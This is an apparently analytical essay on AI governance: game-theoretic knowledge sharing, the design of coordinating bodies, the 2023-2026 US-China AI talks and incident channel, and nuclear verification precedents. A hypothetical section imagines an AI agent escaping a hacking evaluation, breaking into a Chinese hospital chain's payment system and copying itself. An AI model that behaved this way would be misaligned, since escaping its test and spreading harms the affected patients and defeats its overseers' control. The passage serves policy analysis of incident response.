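A coordinating body cannot pass on knowledge that the leading state keeps to itself. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model when a leader would choose to share some of its knowledge. Two states do AI research, and one is ahead. Research costs money and sometimes produces a discovery, but it can also cause an accident that harms both states. The states split the benefit of any knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps the whole benefit of what it alone knows. Each discovery also has a small chance of being a breakthrough that ends the race, after which the winner gains and the other state loses in every period.

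The two states can avoid a race if the follower stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The follower gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. Having only one state experimenting also means fewer accidents.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, so sharing one costs the leader 0.45 per period. Winning the race is worth 1 per period and losing it costs 4. Whether the two reach a deal then depends on how far apart they are:

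| Discoveries by which the leader is ahead | Does the leader want the deal? | Does the follower want it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No, it has a good chance of winning |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | No, the follower is too unlikely to catch up | Yes |

If the harm from losing the race were 1 instead of 4, the leader would refuse to share no matter how close the follower was. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier, because they give the leader more reason to share with a rival that might otherwise win.

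A middle range like this appears when discoveries come often enough, each is unlikely to be the breakthrough, a lot depends on winning, and ordinary advances are moderately valuable. If ordinary advances are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without getting anything in return. If they are worth a great deal, the two states race regardless of the gap between them.

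The leader could instead pay the follower to stay out of the race, which sometimes works when sharing does not. But payments let the gap widen, and the leader may eventually be so far ahead that it has no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresees this will refuse the money at the start. Sharing avoids the problem because it keeps the follower close enough to threaten to race again.

Imperfect monitoring need not prevent a deal. In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret until an accident reveals it. The follower may still prefer to comply if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely to be damaging. In another version, the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares discoveries at fixed intervals. If the leader makes no discoveries for a while, it may run out of things to share, and the deal can collapse because the follower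 cannot tell bad luck from cheating. A body with access to the leader's laboratories could perhaps tell which it was, but Stafford and Trager do not model one.

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected, and several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The final treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968, also promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. The historian Dane Swango disputes that this was a trade, arguing that Washington had not committed itself to helping the countries that signed. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to winning those countries over, whatever Washington intended. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more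 likely to pursue weapons, although one of those studies also finds that joining the treaty makes them less likely to start.

The model supports the argument about imbalance less than it first appears to. The follower knows more every year, but the gap never closes, and the follower gives up any chance of reaching the breakthrough first. Chinese officials who already suspect that the United States wants to hold them in second place would have to agree to stay there. The leader also shares only because the follower could start racing again. A body that took this ability away, for example by controlling the follower's chips, could leave the follower unable to make the leader keep sharing.

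The paper is a preliminary draft, and the parameters in its examples are not estimates of real quantities. Nobody knows whether a seven-month American lead is closer to one discovery in the model or to three.

### Whether a body can keep a member's secrets

A leading state that shares its older discoveries will still want to protect its newer ones, and verification risks exposing them. A coordinating body that told its members only whether a state had complied would risk exposing less than inspections by a rival would.

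A coordinating body might also reduce the imbalance in information. When two states inspect each other, the one with better engineers can learn more from the same visit, because they may notice a clever cooling system or an unusual way of linking chips. If the body did the inspecting and gave both governments the same one-line answer, the better engineers would have nothing extra to work with.

A coordinating body could increase the imbalance in information. It would need engineers who know enough to search a large data centre for a hidden training run, and they would probably come mostly from the United States and China. If the American engineers reported privately to Washington, the United States would learn the secrets of every member the body inspected, while the other members would learn only the verdicts.

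Members can make it harder to use inspections for spying by sending teams of mixed nationality, forbidding inspectors to take raw data away, and paying them from the body's budget so that they do not depend on their home governments. None of these measures would stop a determined intelligence service, but each would force it to deceive more people. Inspection can also be informative without revealing secrets. Koremenos and colleagues note that a state's willingness to accept inspection is useful evidence about its goals, even before the inspectors find anything.

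Secrecy also disadvantages the weaker members. A government with its own satellites and spies can check the body's verdict against what it already knows, but one without them has to take it on trust. If the staff were wrong, or under pressure from a powerful member, the weaker government would be the last to find out.

### Formal votes and informal influence

An equal vote would matter a lot to a country that builds no advanced AI, since it has few other ways to influence Washington and Beijing. But strong states seldom offer one on matters they care about. Koremenos and colleagues expect members that contribute more to demand more control, and the others to grant it to keep them involved. Their example is the Security Council, whose permanent members got a veto because the UN considered their money and armies essential to carrying out its decisions. By the same logic, the United States and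 China would ask for special powers in an AI body, because the body could do little without them.

The body could also give every member a veto. This would protect a weak state from decisions that would harm it, but it would also let either of the leading states block anything. Members could postpone part of the choice by starting with unanimity and switching to majority rule later. For the first thirty years of the Antarctic Treaty, changes required unanimous consent. After that, any member could press for renegotiation under majority rule, and by then all of them had a better idea of what the treaty required them to give up. Thirty years is a very long time in AI, so an AI body could switch after two or three.

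Randall Stone doubts that we can learn much from such rules. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), he argues that powerful states accept formal rules that favour others because they can override those rules informally when an issue matters enough to them. For instance, they might pressure the staff or settle a question before a vote. Weaker members tolerate this if it does not happen too often, because the body is worth more to them with the powerful states in it.

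If Stone is right, weaker members still gain something, since the written rules govern ordinary business. A small country could have a real say in how a body words its testing standards or which languages it tests models in. But the most important decisions in AI safety would not be ordinary. If the staff concluded that an American company had to stop training its best model, Washington would have strong reason to use whatever informal influence it had. Weaker members might then have no say in the decisions they had joined to influence.

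Weak states may join a coordinating body even if they get little from it. Lloyd Gruber explains in *Ruling the World* (2000) that strong states can sometimes go ahead without the others and so make staying out worse than joining on the strong states' terms.

Suppose a country gets benefits worth 10 from buying American and Chinese AI. The United States and China then set up a body and agree to sell their best models only to members that accept its rules. The country would now get 4 outside the body and 7 inside it, so it joins and ends up 3 worse off than before.

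The old 10 may not be the right comparison, though. If AI agents had become so dangerous that the country would have dropped to 5 without the body, membership at 7 leaves it better off. Joining proves little, as Gruber's argument shows, but it is not necessarily a loss. To tell whether a country gained or lost by joining, one has to estimate what would have happened without the body.

### What it costs to cheat or leave

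When a strong state breaks a bilateral agreement, it offends only one partner, which may not be able to convince others of the breach. A coordinating body can keep a record of members' conduct that all of them see. Koremenos and colleagues compare this with the merchant courts of medieval Europe, which tracked how traders behaved and informed their prospective partners. A trader who cheated one stranger could expect others to refuse to deal with him.

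They argue that such exposure can influence even the most powerful states, by harming their reputation abroad or causing trouble for their leaders at home. When they wrote in 2001, states typically obeyed the World Trade Organization's rulings, though it had no power to enforce them. They also cite Eric Posner's argument that even a court that cannot tell who broke an agreement may discourage cheating, because both sides' reputations suffer when the agreement collapses. This could be useful for an AI agreement, where each government would deny having broken it first. The threat of a damaged reputation would be less effective against a state that cared little about its reputation.

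Penalties imposed through international bodies tend to fall more heavily on weak countries. The World Bank can withhold loans, which threatens countries that need to borrow but not those that lend. The World Trade Organization lets the injured country retaliate within set limits, but a small country's tariffs may hardly affect a large one. An AI body that punished cheating by cutting off access to advanced chips would have the same problem, because it could hurt most members far more than the country whose companies design the chips.

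Strong states may not need to cheat or leave. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), argue that they keep control by moving between forums. When a body becomes inconvenient, they take the issue to another where they have more influence, and weaker states have to start again. Koremenos and colleagues describe a similar move, which they present as states choosing the institution that works best. The World Intellectual Property Organization seemed the natural place for patent rules, but the countries that generate most patents moved the issue to the World Trade Organization because it offered better enforcement. This was better for countries that owned patents, but countries that mostly paid to use them had less reason to want strict enforcement.

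Strong states can also avoid creating a formal body by meeting in an informal group such as the G7, which has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that states use such groups when they need more speed, flexibility or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, offers a less flattering explanation, supported by data on organisations created since 1950. He argues that informal groups let officials in powerful states keep their autonomy and help politicians get around domestic opponents of their foreign policy. If Roger is right, American officials might prefer an informal group on AI even if a formal body would work better.

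Moving to another forum has a drawback, however, if the old one provides something the strong state needs. The United States could take AI safety out of a global body and discuss it only with its allies, but it would then lose the information the body had provided about Chinese developers. A body that mainly held meetings would be easy to abandon, but Washington would find it much harder to give up one with inspectors in Chinese data centres, as would Beijing if the body had inspectors in American ones.

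### How to tell a reduced imbalance from a shifted one

Supporters and critics can both find evidence for their view in the same coordinating body, supporters in its voting rules and critics in how decisions are made in practice. Testing their arguments is easier if we separate two outcomes. A body has reduced an imbalance if the imbalance is smaller than it would have been without the body. It has shifted the imbalance if members become more equal in one respect but the stronger ones keep their advantage in another way.

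Suppose the United States gave up a veto in an AI body in return for the right to choose the head of testing. Voting power would be more equal, but if the new head never examined American models that Washington wanted left alone, the imbalance would only have moved from voting to testing. If the head did examine such models and the United States accepted the results, the body would have reduced the imbalance. The written rules would be the same in both cases, so observers could distinguish them only by how the body behaved.

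Most of a coordinating body's decisions do not show whether its members are following the rules or deferring to power. If a body makes 100 decisions and its strongest member is content with 95 of them, those 95 would look the same in either case, and only the other five can show which it was. If the strongest member lost all five votes and complied, that would be strong evidence that the body reduces imbalance, even though that member got its way 95 per cent of the time.

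A complete absence of disputes is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the members agree or that the staff have learned not to propose anything the strongest member would dislike. If they are public, draft reports, abandoned investigations and complaints from weaker members can help show which is true. What a member loses by leaving is also easier to judge after one has left or seriously threatened to.

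The same four questions apply to each of the following cases. These include bilateral arrangements as well as coordinating bodies, because the bilateral cases show what rivals can manage without a body. The question about disliked outcomes deserves the most weight because it is the one to which Keohane and Mearsheimer would expect different answers.

| Question | Evidence that the arrangement reduced an imbalance | Evidence that it shifted or preserved one |
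|---|---|---|
| Did weaker members learn more? | They learned things they could not have found out alone | Stronger members chose what the others could see, or learned much more themselves |
| Did secrets stay protected? | Members learned whether a state was complying and little else | One member used the checks to gather intelligence on another |
| Did decisions follow the rules or power? | The written procedure explains the outcome even when members disagreed | The outcome matches what the strongest member wanted, whatever the procedure |
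| What happened when the strongest member disliked the outcome? | It complied, or paid a real price for refusing | It overrode the decision, moved the issue elsewhere or left at little cost |

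## The United States–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China deal with each other directly on AI, without a coordinating body. Their governments first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023, dropped them after Donald Trump returned to office, and resumed them in 2026. By late November 2026 the talks had produced a dialogue, an agreement to set up an incident channel, and two understandings about human control of weapons. None of these involves inspections or limits on what either country's companies can build.

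### Woodside, Geneva and the nuclear understanding

The 2023 talks took place in Woodside, a town south of San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister had seemed serious in Woodside about wanting an emergency channel for AI. The two governments agreed to continue the talks in Switzerland in 2024.

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese side treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls on advanced chips bound for China. The newspaper names only one participant, Daniel Remler, an American who led AI policy at the State Department, so the account may be one-sided.

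Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gives two explanations. Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap", and they were less convinced than the Americans that AI would soon match people at every intellectual task, so losing control of it seemed a remote danger. Remler doubts that China is so uninterested in building such AI. He thinks China has fallen behind because its laboratories lack computing power, and that its officials know more about the risks than they admit.

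These explanations lead to different expectations. If Chinese officials thought the danger was remote, they will probably take it more seriously as their own models become more capable. If they mainly objected to the chip restrictions, safety talks would keep turning into trade talks however capable the models became.

In Peru that November, the two presidents still agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A military could still use AI to interpret radar warnings or suggest targets, so the Los Angeles Times overstates the agreement when it describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Both governments probably gave up little, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine decide whether to launch. Sullivan valued the agreement because it showed that the two governments could agree on anything about AI.

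Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but it showed little interest. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said in May 2026 that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. They saw AI as a race with a single winner and wanted the United States to speed up.

### Why the talks resumed

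In spring 2026, Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior American official said the White House had not yet decided how formal the channel should be. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to launch government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the meeting had put AI into "a more pragmatic framework" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

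Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side of the talks. In April, he estimated that the United States was only three to six months ahead of China, the Miami Herald reported. In May, he said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that he expected to write American practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official who already suspected a trap could cite that remark as evidence, because it describes the leading country using safety rules to extend its influence.

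Chinese commentators, by contrast, argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times (2026). Each side therefore attributed the other's willingness to talk to its own strength. Fear of models like Mythos is a simpler explanation, because hackers with such a model could attack either country, whichever was ahead.

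Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first AI talks of Trump's presidency in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent concentrated on creating an incident channel. The AI talks took place during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and the two governments prepared the next round through the same trade channels. This arrangement lets negotiators offer concessions on tariffs as well as on AI, but a dispute over soybeans or rare earths could also interrupt discussions about runaway agents.

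### What the two governments agreed in September

The White House announced the agreement on 25 September 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which has only a few sentences on AI. According to the fact sheet, the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to set up a channel for incidents.

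The Chinese Foreign Ministry published a one-page account the next day. It listed the same three things, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House reported that both sides had agreed on Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, while Chinese accounts continued to refer to artificial intelligence. The difference in terms would hardly matter in an emergency, but because the governments issued separate statements, each can rely on its own version if they later disagree about what they promised.

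The two governments also described the purpose of cooperation differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 28 September a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) quotes him calling such exchanges an important way to develop AI that benefits people widely. China would have more allies in a UN forum than in bilateral talks, so its preference for the UN may partly reflect a desire for influence as well as principle.

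Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said that, besides sending each other alerts, the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, also quotes him saying that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Bessent did not say whether the exchange would include elicitation techniques.

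Gilad Abiri goes further, arguing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would shift the dialogue from warning about accidents to preventing them. It would also raise the problem of relative gains, because a testing requirement that delayed every new model by three months would put the country with more new models at a greater disadvantage.

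### One alert, step by step

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack, and the agent escapes the test and breaks into the payment system of a Chinese hospital chain. The September agreement is meant for this kind of event, but Washington and Beijing would have to improvise most of the response.

The hospital chain's engineers would probably notice first. They would see strange traffic from rented servers and not know who was responsible. The American company might take days to trace it to its own agent, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But in this case Washington would have to send the warning, and it would be the last to learn of the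 attack. Beijing would do better to ask Washington whether the agent was American, but neither government has said whether the other must answer such a question.

Ownership is even less clear if the agent runs on an open-weight model. A criminal in a third country could download a Chinese model and use it to attack American hospitals. The Chinese developer would have no record of the attack, because the model would not be running on its computers. Beijing and Washington might reasonably disagree about whether this was an incident involving one of China's models.

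#### From the company to the channel

Once the American company suspects its agent, someone has to tell the government. The September statements cover only what the two governments will do and place no duty on companies. The company's lawyers might advise it to wait until it is certain, particularly if an admission could lead to a lawsuit. If it does report the escape, the official who receives the report has to know that the channel exists and who runs it. EconoTimes notes that the public statements do not identify who would staff it.

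Officials would then have to decide whether the event is serious enough for an alert. Berkowitz points out that the two governments have not made clear which incidents would qualify. Suppose American companies lose control of an agent 200 times a year, usually for a few minutes, and four of those agents reach a Chinese network. If every loss of control required an alert, Beijing would receive 200. Of these, 196 would be useless to Chinese defenders but would show how often American laboratories make mistakes. If only break-ins required an alert, Beijing would receive four, each possibly after the damage had begun. If only serious damage required one, Washington could stay silent about the hospital chain until patients were unable to pay or doctors had lost their records.

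The governments also need to decide how certain an official must be before sending a warning. An official who is 40 per cent sure that an American agent is responsible could send one and risk being wrong, or wait. If the agent enters another 50 computers each day, waiting four days would leave the hospital chain with 200 more to repair.

#### What to disclose

More detail would help the hospital chain more, but it would also increase American exposure.

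| What Washington sends | How it helps | How Beijing could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that an American agent may be responsible | Chinese officials know that the attack may be an accident | They can embarrass Washington or demand that the company stop its work |
| The addresses of the servers the agent is using | Engineers can block them and look for other victims | They may learn how the company runs its agents |
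| The software flaw that let the agent in | Engineers can repair it | Chinese intelligence can use it against systems that nobody has repaired |
| Full logs of the agent's actions and reasoning | Engineers can reconstruct the attack and find anything left behind | Chinese developers can train their own models on the logs |

The last row is particularly awkward for Washington given the American accusations of distillation, because it would hand over a detailed record of an American model carrying out a difficult attack. Washington could remove the reasoning and send only a list of the computers the agent entered, but Chinese officials would then have to trust that the list was complete.

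Beijing would also reveal information about its defences by replying. If it confirmed which computers the agent had entered, it would tell Washington which defences had failed. If it said it already knew about the attack, it would reveal something about how well it monitors its networks.

A dishonest sender could also exploit the channel. American intelligence could deliberately break into the hospital chain and then report a runaway agent. Beijing would want the logs to check the report, but Washington would have legitimate reasons to withhold them even if the report were true. A short notice is therefore least convincing when relations are worst. A record of honest warnings about smaller incidents might make it more convincing, which is a reason to set a fairly low reporting threshold at first.

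#### Stopping the agent

Washington could probably stop the agent by telling the company to switch off the servers it runs on. If the agent had copied itself to Chinese computers, Chinese engineers would have to shut down those copies. The two governments have not said who would direct that work, how quickly the receiving government must respond, or whether it should hold off on retaliation in the meantime.

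The two governments might not use the same channel. In September they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If the agent had entered a military hospital, Chinese commanders might have called their American counterparts before the American company's report reached the people running the AI channel. Two sets of American officials could then have given Beijing different answers.

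### Shenzhen and the chip restrictions

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule tightening China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore restricting Chinese AI development while he was arranging to cooperate with China on AI safety.

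Bessent sees no contradiction between keeping the American lead in AI and holding a dialogue with China. After returning from Shenzhen, he said that the best protection against foreign AI was for American laboratories "to maintain their substantial lead" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*, 2026). On this view, the lead protects the United States from Chinese models and the dialogue deals with accidents. That works if the two dangers are separate, but a lead would not help much against an American agent that escaped, and trying to keep the lead by moving faster could make an escape more likely.

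Beijing went ahead with the meeting despite the restrictions. Chinese officials may now value the talks more than they did in Geneva, where they used a safety meeting to complain about export controls. They may also have wanted to protect other business with Trump, such as tariffs.

#### Human control of military AI

Bessent announced the Shenzhen meeting's main AI result on American television on 20 November. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

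The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi could have accepted the principle as Bessent describes it but preferred not to publish it. However, Bessent is the only source for the military part, and China could later say it had agreed to nothing so specific.

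Even Bessent's own descriptions allow different readings. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break a rule requiring human involvement in every military decision, but probably not a rule about major operations. If a general approved an offensive and AI then chose every target, that would satisfy a rule about starting operations, although a machine would be making most of the decisions about whom to kill.

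Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, wants the governments to define which decisions people must make. Without a definition, he argues, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Compliance would still be hard to verify. An inspector might see an officer press a button but could not tell whether the officer had thought about the target or just accepted the AI's suggestion. Neither military is likely to show a rival enough of its command system for the rival to find out.

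#### The November exchange and the G20

In September the White House had promised another AI exchange by November, but it was unclear what that exchange would be. The Korea Times took it to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* later reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that Trump and Xi also planned to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could settle there what an alert should contain, but neither president has emphasized the details so far.

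### Who is right about the value of talking

Remler is wary of repeating earlier mistakes. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by presenting itself as the weaker party. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cybersecurity agreements, which Washington came to think had disadvantaged American companies. Remler does not reject talks, but wants the United States to enter them with modest expectations and a clear idea of its own interests.

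Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, finds the modest results more encouraging. He said after the September summit that regular contact between officials and ways to manage crises could keep relations stable for longer than friendship between two presidents would. Sullivan's experience supports part of this, because the Geneva talks depended on one American administration and stopped when it lost power.

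Remler's warning applies more to some forms of cooperation than to others. If China asked for chips or a delay in American development in return for better safety, the United States could lose something hard to recover. A short warning about an escaped agent gives away much less, and Washington would want the same warning from Beijing. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case against exchanging testing techniques or full logs through the channel than against having a channel.

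Wang's optimism is justified only if officials use regular meetings to settle the practical questions before an incident. If they spend each meeting repeating that AI has risks and benefits, the people responding to the hospital attack will know little more than they did in 2023.

### The four questions for a bilateral channel

There is little public sign that China, as the follower, has learned more from the dialogue than the United States, though it might have expected to. It could learn about Mythos from Anthropic's announcements and its own engineers, without help from American diplomats. The Americans learned in Geneva what Chinese officials wanted to discuss, but could not tell whether those officials were really unconcerned about losing control of AI.

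Both governments seem to have kept their secrets, mainly because they have shared so little. Neither the November 2024 understanding nor the Shenzhen one calls for either military to open its systems, and no alert sent through the AI channel has become public. The first serious alert would test that secrecy much better, since officials would have to decide under pressure how much to reveal.

The talks have no voting rules, so either government can refuse anything it dislikes. This gives China more protection than it might have in a body where American allies outnumbered its own. American power still influences what the two governments discuss, and China has not been able to bargain away the chip restrictions. But that power has limits. China changed the subject in Geneva, and in 2026 Washington could not get it to use the same name for the technology. Other countries whose networks might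 suffer in an incident have no say in the talks, and the September agreement does not commit either government to warning them.

Leaving the talks was easy. Trump's team let them lapse, and the United States, the stronger side, faced no visible consequences and returned when Mythos gave it a reason to. China was equally free to leave over the November chip rule. The incident channel has no published exit terms either, so a government that stopped answering during a crisis would not break any written rule.

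## Nuclear verification between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union went much further than Washington and Beijing have so far. From 1988 until 2020, with one gap of a little over a year, American inspectors visited Soviet and then Russian missile sites, and Moscow's inspectors visited American ones. The two governments wrote the rules, supplied the inspectors and judged the results without a coordinating body.

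### Sharing a lock

In the early 1960s, Washington gave Moscow the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, which are coded locks for nuclear weapons. This exchange, one of their earlier ones, involved no inspectors and helped a rival that had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States.

A 2024 paper by the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when states can share such technology, comparing cases in which the United States managed or failed to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he finds that the outcome depends mainly on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. Complex technology requires engineers from both sides to work together closely, so each side risks exposing sensitive information.

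The early locks on nuclear weapons needed little cooperation, because Soviet engineers who knew that American weapons had a coded switch could design one for their own. Later locks sit deep inside the warhead, and an engineer can hardly explain how to make one difficult to bypass without discussing the warhead too.

AI safety measures differ in the same way. American officials could describe a rule requiring two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, and a Chinese laboratory could adopt it without revealing anything. A tool that examines a model's internal workings for signs of deception would be harder to share. American engineers might have to study the Chinese model to adapt the tool, and would probably reveal some of what they knew about their own models.

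RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also draws on the locks. It suggests that Washington may be safer working with China on risk management protocols and incident reporting than on technical projects. But it adds that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, so avoiding technical work now could make it harder to start in an emergency.

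### Measuring each other's explosions

Verifying compliance with a treaty required much more contact between the two governments than describing a lock for nuclear weapons. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT). It did not take effect until December 1990, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately.

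Seismometers can record the shaking from a nuclear test thousands of kilometres away, so the host country reveals very little. But the strength of the shaking depends on the rock as well as the bomb. Supporters of this method expected to estimate the size of an explosion to within a factor of about 1.3 once they had calibrated their instruments for the Soviet site. The Reagan administration said remote measurements were not accurate enough, and from 1983 it pressed for measurements at the test site.

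The United States wanted to use a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and equipment on the surface records how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion sends out a faster shock wave at first, so the speed indicates the size. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* concludes that such techniques could monitor compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, although they are more intrusive than seismometers.

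Both sides had reason to worry about the intrusion. Foreign engineers had to spend time at a secret test site, and their cable could pick up the bomb's electromagnetic pulse, which gives clues to its design. The host could block the pulse with an extra device, but the visitors then had to make sure the device did not distort their measurement.

The two governments tried out the methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each side could measure the same explosion with nearby instruments and distant seismometers, then compare the results. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated from seismic waves that the Soviet explosion was 113 kilotons. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor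 of 1.3, the true figure was between 87 and 147 kilotons, which is within the 150-kiloton limit. An estimate of 130 kilotons would have been harder to interpret, because the range would have extended past the limit to 169.

Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping the two sides make progress on arms control agreements. Both sides gained practice with the instruments, and each got a well-measured explosion with which to calibrate its seismometers. However, both tests were prearranged and had the host's help, so they revealed little about how well the methods would work against a government trying to cheat.

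American and Chinese engineers could run a similar experiment on AI. Each team would measure the computing power used by an ordinary training run at the other's data centre, then compare its measurement with the host's records. Both sides would learn whether the measuring tools worked, and what else the tools revealed, before an agreement depended on them.

### How New START worked

The last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons was New START, which took effect in February 2011 and gave the two sides seven years to get within its limits. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, reported the figures that the two governments announced in February 2018:

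| | Limit | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 1,550 | 1,444 | 1,350 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 527 | 652 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 779 | 800 |

#### Data and notifications

Twice a year, each government sent the other updated figures, including the number of warheads on the missiles at each base. Between these updates, both had to report changes, such as a missile going into storage. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, so an inspector who found one at a base could check whether it was supposed to be there. Each side also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which gave the other time to watch for it by satellite.

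The two governments sent these messages through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices set up in each capital for this purpose. Unlike the planned AI incident channel, the centers worked from a fixed list of events to report, and their staff built up years of routine practice in handling the messages.

#### Inspections

Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten, called Type One, were at bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight were for weapons and facilities that were not in active use. START I, an earlier treaty, had allowed 28. But *Verification of New START*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that one Type One inspection covered what had taken two inspections under START I, and that Russia had fewer sites left to visit.

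The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how inspectors counted warheads. The hosts declared how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors then picked one missile and inspected it to check the number. The hosts could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their shape.

The hosts had to give their numbers before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose, which made lying risky. If Russia had given false numbers for one missile in ten, ten random inspections would have had a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one of them. If it had given false numbers for only one in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10 per cent.

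New START could tolerate this weakness because small amounts of cheating hardly mattered. If Russia had added one warhead to each of a tenth of its missiles and bombers in 2018, it would have gained about 50 warheads, or 3 per cent of the limit. That would not have changed either side's ability to destroy the other.

The two governments also exchanged recordings from up to five missile test flights a year "on a parity basis", so neither had to hand over more than it received.

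#### The commission

A Bilateral Consultative Commission dealt with practical problems and had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. It consisted of delegations from the two governments and could not overrule either government, so it was not a coordinating body. Its work could be very detailed. For example, its *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set out how the two sides would demonstrate the equipment for playing back flight recordings.

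#### How much the two sides used it

By February 2018 the two countries had carried out 252 inspections under New START, the maximum for seven years at 18 per country per year. About two years later the total was 328, along with 19,852 notifications, or about six a day, according to State Department figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. The inspection total never rose further, because visits stopped during the pandemic and did not resume.

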